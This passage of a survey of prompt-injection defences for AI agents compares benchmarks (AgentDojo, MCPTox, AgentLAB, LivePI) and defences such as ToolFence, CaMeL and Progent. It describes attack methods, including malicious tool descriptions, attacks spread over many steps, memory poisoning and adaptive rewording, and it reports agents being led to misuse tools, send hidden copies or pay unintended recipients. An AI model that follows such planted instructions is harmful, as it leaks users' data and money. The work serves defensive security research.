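Missed attacks are more dangerous than false alarms, which waste a reviewer's time. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all with malicious tool descriptions. Snyk recommended mcp-scan after the postmark-mcp theft, but acknowledged that the theft relied on a code change, not on text aimed at a model.

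*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents SCAN-MCP, which tries to reduce false alarms by combining a language model with analysis that traces each tool's code. Its designers measure precision, the share of a scanner's reports that they can confirm in a sandbox. A scanner can have high precision and still miss many attacks.

A clean result can also mean that the scanner never read the code. Schipper, who runs a scanner, notes that dashboards typically show the same green mark whether a scanner found no problems or never checked. His scanner labels unchecked cases "insufficient evidence", and 1,944 servers had that label in September 2026.

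Bishop Fox, a security company, advises organisations to keep an internal registry of reviewed servers and to review each one again before updating it. Docker pins each MCP server in its public catalogue to an exact version of the source code, has AI models examine every proposed update, and leaves the final decision to a person. Reviewing only the changes makes an addition like the one in postmark-mcp much easier to notice. The hidden recipient was on line 231 of the program, but it was almost the only difference between two versions. Koi found the theft in a similar way, when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16.

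## What tests show about security, usefulness and cost

Researchers who design a defence usually test it by giving an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank or shop and planting attacks in what the agent reads. They count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Most use benchmarks, shared collections of such tests, to compare defences.

### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Size |
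|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Emails, web pages and other tool results | 629 pairs of a user's task and an attack |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | Several places, including tool results and the agent's stored memory | Ten kinds of work |
| AgentLAB | Several messages or records, over many steps | 644 cases |
| MCPTox | The description of a tool | 1,348 cases |

AgentDojo's software inspects the simulated accounts at the end of each run and counts an attack as successful only if the agent transferred the money or sent the message. ASB also tests attacks on memory, in which an instruction planted during one task is saved as a note and retrieved during another.

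In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built attacks that unfold gradually. A group of language models plans each attack, writes its text and revises it based on the agent's responses. Each step is meant to look like a natural result of the one before. In two of the five attack types, the user is the attacker, so those types don't apply to an email assistant whose user is the victim.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and added a tool with a malicious description. As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the description is meant to make the agent misuse a genuine tool. Across 20 model settings, an average of 36.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and every model refused fewer than 3 per cent of them outright. When the researchers put attack texts from older benchmarks into tool descriptions, almost none worked. A good score against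 malicious emails is therefore little evidence that an agent will resist malicious descriptions, and the reverse is probably true as well.

### Why attack success and utility belong together

Most tests report three figures:

- clean utility = user tasks completed ÷ all runs without an attack
- utility under attack = user tasks completed ÷ all runs with an attack
- attack success rate = attacks that reached their goal ÷ all runs with an attack

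An email assistant that never called a tool would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also be unable to send Dana the notes. Weak models also have low attack success rates without any defence. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, which tests SARA, reports that only 4.0 per cent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the small model Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, compared with 21.3 per cent against Qwen3 32B. But the small model completed only 34 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 63 per cent for the larger one. Between 19 and 35 per cent of the small model's tool calls failed, so many runs broke down before an attack could take effect.

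Utility under attack can also be misleading, because it counts every run in which the user's task succeeds. If Dana gets the notes and a stranger gets a hidden copy, the run counts as both a completed task and a successful attack.

Things can still go wrong when the attack success rate is zero. Yu and colleagues ran 288 attacks on a banking assistant protected by NOMOS, and none sent money to the attacker. In eight runs, however, the attack prompted the assistant to pay someone the account holder had paid before. NOMOS allowed these payments because its rule accepted known payees. With a different model, such payments occurred in 11 of 140 runs and totalled $41,250 in simulated money.

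### ToolFence against other defences

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with other defences on four models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove suspicious instructions from incoming text. AttriGuard replays the agent's decision with outside text given less influence and checks whether the agent still proposes the same call. Each cell shows clean utility, then attack success, in per cent.

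| Defence | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentLAB | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 / 21.2 | 71.5 / 40.2 | 62.4 / 76.3 | 67.2 / 38.1 |
| PromptArmor | 63.2 / 0.8 | 65.1 / 24.2 | 60.4 / 60.3 | 64.2 / 22.4 |
| AttriGuard | 61.2 / 0.0 | 63.4 / 12.3 | 58.2 / 38.1 | 62.3 / 16.4 |
| CaMeL | 43.1 / 0.0 | 45.3 / 10.4 | 40.1 / 35.2 | 44.4 / 12.3 |
| ToolFence | 64.3 / 0.0 | 67.2 / 4.2 | 61.1 / 29.4 | 65.4 / 6.1 |

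Three of these defences stopped every AgentDojo attack, so that benchmark can no longer rank them by security, but they differ in usefulness. Without attacks, ToolFence lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by 2.0 percentage points and CaMeL lowered it by 23.2. Under attack, the agent completed 62.1 per cent of tasks with ToolFence and 55.2 per cent without it, probably because blocked attacks no longer diverted it from its task.

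In MCPTox, the malicious text arrives with the tool list, before any tool has run. This puts a filter on tool results at a disadvantage, but it suits ToolFence's design because the model that drafts the permissions never reads an outside server's descriptions.

Li and colleagues used only 150 MCPTox cases and adapted all four benchmarks to a common test environment, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. They also changed their ASB test after finding that attacks on memory alone succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, which made the defences hard to compare. The ASB figures above come from a mix of memory attacks and malicious tool results.

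Li and colleagues also used AgentDojo to separately measure within-tool hijacking, in which an attack changes only an argument to a tool the task already uses. Another defence, ToolFilter, asks a model which tools a task needs and hides the rest. It blocked many attacks that required an extra tool, but let through noticeably more of the within-tool attacks. ToolFence kept successful attacks of both kinds close to zero on all four models.

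### What each part of ToolFence contributes

To find out which parts of ToolFence matter, its designers removed them one at a time and repeated the ASB test with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Version | Utility under attack | Attack success | Model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| No limits on argument values | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
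| No new permissions during the task | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| No reuse of earlier approvals | 44.3% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 2.4× |
| A model reviews every call instead | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |

When the reviewer could not add permissions, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence. A policy drafted from the request alone was evidently too narrow for many of these tasks. Letting the reviewer expand the policy raised attack success by only 0.3 points.

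The last row is less favourable to ToolFence's central idea, because a language model that reviewed every call allowed 7.0 per cent of attacks, only 1.9 points more than the full system. On these attacks, the fixed program's main advantage over a model was speed. A person can also inspect the program's rules, an advantage the table can't measure.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised proposals and added ToolFence's conditions one by one. With a check on the tool alone, the software accepted 89 per cent of the proposals. Adding a check on the source of each argument reduced this to 81 per cent, a check on the stage of the task to 41 per cent, and a limit on the number of uses to under 2 per cent. The researchers had added proposals made at the wrong stage and repeats of used-up permissions to the collection, so the size of the last two reductions depends partly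 on how many such cases they included.

### Attacks spread over many steps

ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where 29.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded with Qwen3-max, 20.1 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini and 38.3 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. In some of these attacks, false records contained options that looked like legitimate next steps. Permission checks help little when an agent makes the wrong choice by following a permitted business process.

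Li and colleagues replayed attacks prepared in advance against a different model. An attacker who could watch ToolFence's refusals and revise the text might do better than these figures suggest.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the extra steps help an attacker. They compared a single planted instruction with a series of them, in both cases without a defence:

| Model | Single instruction | Spread over several steps |
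|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Testing GPT-5.1 only with single instructions would have understated the danger tenfold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both kinds of attack, but 38.8 per cent of attacks through its stored memory succeeded. Filtering with a small classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions also cut the attack success rate, from 21.5 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 79.9 to 12.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers don't report how many ordinary tasks the classifier disrupted. In SARA's AgentDojo tests, a similar detector lowered the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed when not under attack from 72 to 44 per cent.

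### Running time and computing cost

On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, an unprotected agent averaged 6.31 seconds per case. PromptArmor took 9.5 seconds, ToolFence took 10.3 (1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent), and CaMeL took 81.7 (12.95 times as long). CaMeL's extra 75 seconds might well bother a user waiting for the assistant to send Friday's notes, though ToolFence's extra four hardly would.

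CaMeL is slow because a model has to write a whole program for each task and rewrite it when it contains errors. The designers of SARA counted tokens instead of seconds, using GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo tasks under attack:

| Defence | Tokens read per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,540 | 280 |
| CaMeL | 28,100 | 1,500 |
| SARA | 25,860 | 930 |

By this measure, CaMeL roughly doubled the amount of text the model read and increased the amount it wrote more than fivefold. Models generate text one token at a time, so the extra writing accounts for part of the delay. The rest may depend on the model and how often its programs fail, so 12.95 is better treated as one measurement than as a fixed property of CaMeL.

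SARA's token overhead grew when tasks were less predictable. On AgentDyn, the benchmark in which agents must revise their plans, it read 2.2 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, because it had more calls to review and the agent had to plan again after refusals. None of these measurements includes the time people spend writing rules and answering requests for approval.

### CaMeL and Progent in other researchers' tests

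Designers who test their own defence choose the models, the settings and often the versions of rival systems they compare it with, so tests run by other people are a useful check.

CaMeL's effect on clean utility varies widely. According to Yu and colleagues, its designers reported losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations, with a fall from 84 to 77 per cent in their headline result. In SARA's AgentDojo tests, the loss was 32 points with GPT-4o mini but only 16 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The loss is evidently much smaller for models that write good programs. Under attack, the Gemini agent completed 78 per cent of its tasks with CaMeL and 57 per cent without it, and no other defence in that comparison did better.

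Results on AgentDyn conflict more sharply. Li, Wen and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent using CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. In SARA's tests, a GPT-4o mini agent using CaMeL completed 25 per cent and a Gemini agent completed 49 per cent. The tests used different numbers of tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The results may depend as much on how the researchers set CaMeL up as on its design.

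In the latest tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. The initial policy alone, written from the user's request, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed that policy and every proposed expansion of it, no attack succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even people could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

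Yu and colleagues, whose NOMOS competes with Progent, ran Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the open model Gemma 4 26B:

| | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Progent still stopped most attacks, but it lowered clean utility by 16.7 points, whereas its designers had measured a loss of about 3 points across all of AgentDojo. The smaller model probably wrote worse policies. Banking is also a hard case. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict payment to the right recipient.

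NOMOS blocked the attacker in those tasks with a general rule that money may go only to payees whom the user has named or paid before. The rule also blocked one of the legitimate bills. With only 16 user tasks, the difference in clean utility between the two systems could be due to chance.

### A test with real accounts

Zhao and colleagues designed LivePI, published in May 2026, to be closer to everyday use. They ran the agent OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, as well as a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. When an attack seemed to succeed, they looked for evidence such as a sent email or a transaction. These are the results for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

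| Where the attack was | Cases | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 20% | 2% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 27.2% | 10.7% | 29.6% |

The total combines channels with very different results. Every attack through a group chat worked, including those on the two other models tested, because OpenClaw's software gave messages from any member of the group the same "user" label as the owner's requests. A better model might not have helped, since the software would still have labelled the stranger's messages as the user's. A test with a simulated mailbox would not have revealed this mistake.

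Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence. One scans incoming text for suspicious patterns, and the other checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence held eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

That is a good result with little disruption, but the test favoured the defence. The researchers wrote seven rules for the resources the attacks targeted, such as the wallet and the firewall, and they say the result shouldn't be taken as general protection. A call held for review counted as a stopped attack, although the reviewer might have approved it. The two layers ran together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many tasks the agent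 finished.

### What fixed attacks can establish

Defences that stopped fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the figures above come from fixed attacks, and many are averages over several wordings of an attack, whereas a real attacker would use whichever wording works best.

A score of zero also needs a margin of error. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate *p* that remains compatible with this result at the 95 per cent level satisfies

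(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*

For LivePI's 169 cases, that is about 1.8 per cent. The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test, so it sets no limit on what a new kind of attack could achieve.

Adaptive tests vary in strength. Yu and colleagues ran 144 adaptive attacks against NOMOS, and none succeeded by the benchmark's measure. But against the unprotected agent, the same attacks succeeded in 34.7 per cent of runs, compared with 46.5 per cent for the standard attacks. Although the adaptive attacks were in principle harder to detect, they were less effective, so NOMOS's result is weaker evidence of security than the word "adaptive" suggests.

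An attacker adapts to a model or a filter by finding wording that gets past it, but no wording can add an address to a fixed list of permitted recipients. The attacker has to find a route that the rule doesn't cover, such as an unrestricted tool argument, a careless reviewer or an image in the reply. A serious test of access control would search for these routes instead of trying more phrasings.

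The age of the models also limits the results. ToolFence's tests used Qwen3-max, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, all of which are weaker than the assistants now in use. A current model would probably fall for fewer attacks without an outside check, so the check would have fewer to prevent. It would probably also write better policies and recover more easily from a refusal, so the loss of utility could be smaller.

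### Resistance inside the model or rules outside it

Some developers rely mainly on training models to ignore planted instructions and on filters that catch what the training misses. Others assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and want rules that it can't override. Many systems use both approaches, but developers disagree about which should be the main defense.

Training can protect more than tool-level access control can, including the wording of a message, the choice between two permitted hotels and the reply on the user's screen. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for leaving attacks on text output unaddressed, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Training also doesn't require a rule for each tool, and it leaves the agent free to handle tasks that no administrator foresaw.

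Attack success rates have also fallen quickly. Without any added defence, 39.9 per cent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, but only 6.8 per cent succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. In the later test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor scored within a point of ToolFence on security and needed no permissions.

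Training can make a model less useful, however. Li and colleagues tested two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3.3 70B. The methods cut AgentDojo attack success from 15.5 per cent to 3.4 and 1.5 per cent respectively, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8 per cent to 50.2 and 48.1. The companies that make the leading models may avoid such losses, though outsiders have trouble checking. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports results on a benchmark drawn from a public contest with 1.8 million attack attempts. Most of that benchmark is private, which prevents developers from training on it but also stops other researchers from repeating the test.

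One argument for outside rules is that some attacks still succeed. If the 2.0 per cent rate held for mailboxes, an attacker who sent 15 messages to each of 1,000 people would succeed against about 20 of them. A rule that allows mail only to Dana would stop hidden copies from going to a stranger in all 1,000 mailboxes, provided the rule was in force and correct. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre favours outside rules, and OpenAI's doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved supports the case for them.

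Much of the disagreement stems from differences between tasks. A rule is easy to write when the user has named one recipient, so there is little reason to accept even a small chance of failure. But a rule strict enough to stop every leak may also block open-ended research, so those tasks have to rely more on the model's own resistance to attack.

Shi and colleagues tested the combination. Adding Progent reduced attack success from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent for Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injection. In these tests, both results were better than either layer achieved alone. But the layers may not fail independently. Progent let through about one in 40 of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-4o, and about one in 14 for Sonnet 4, though the second ratio is based on only a handful of attacks. If it holds up, attacks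 that get past a well-trained model are also harder for the rules to stop, and multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how often the combination fails.
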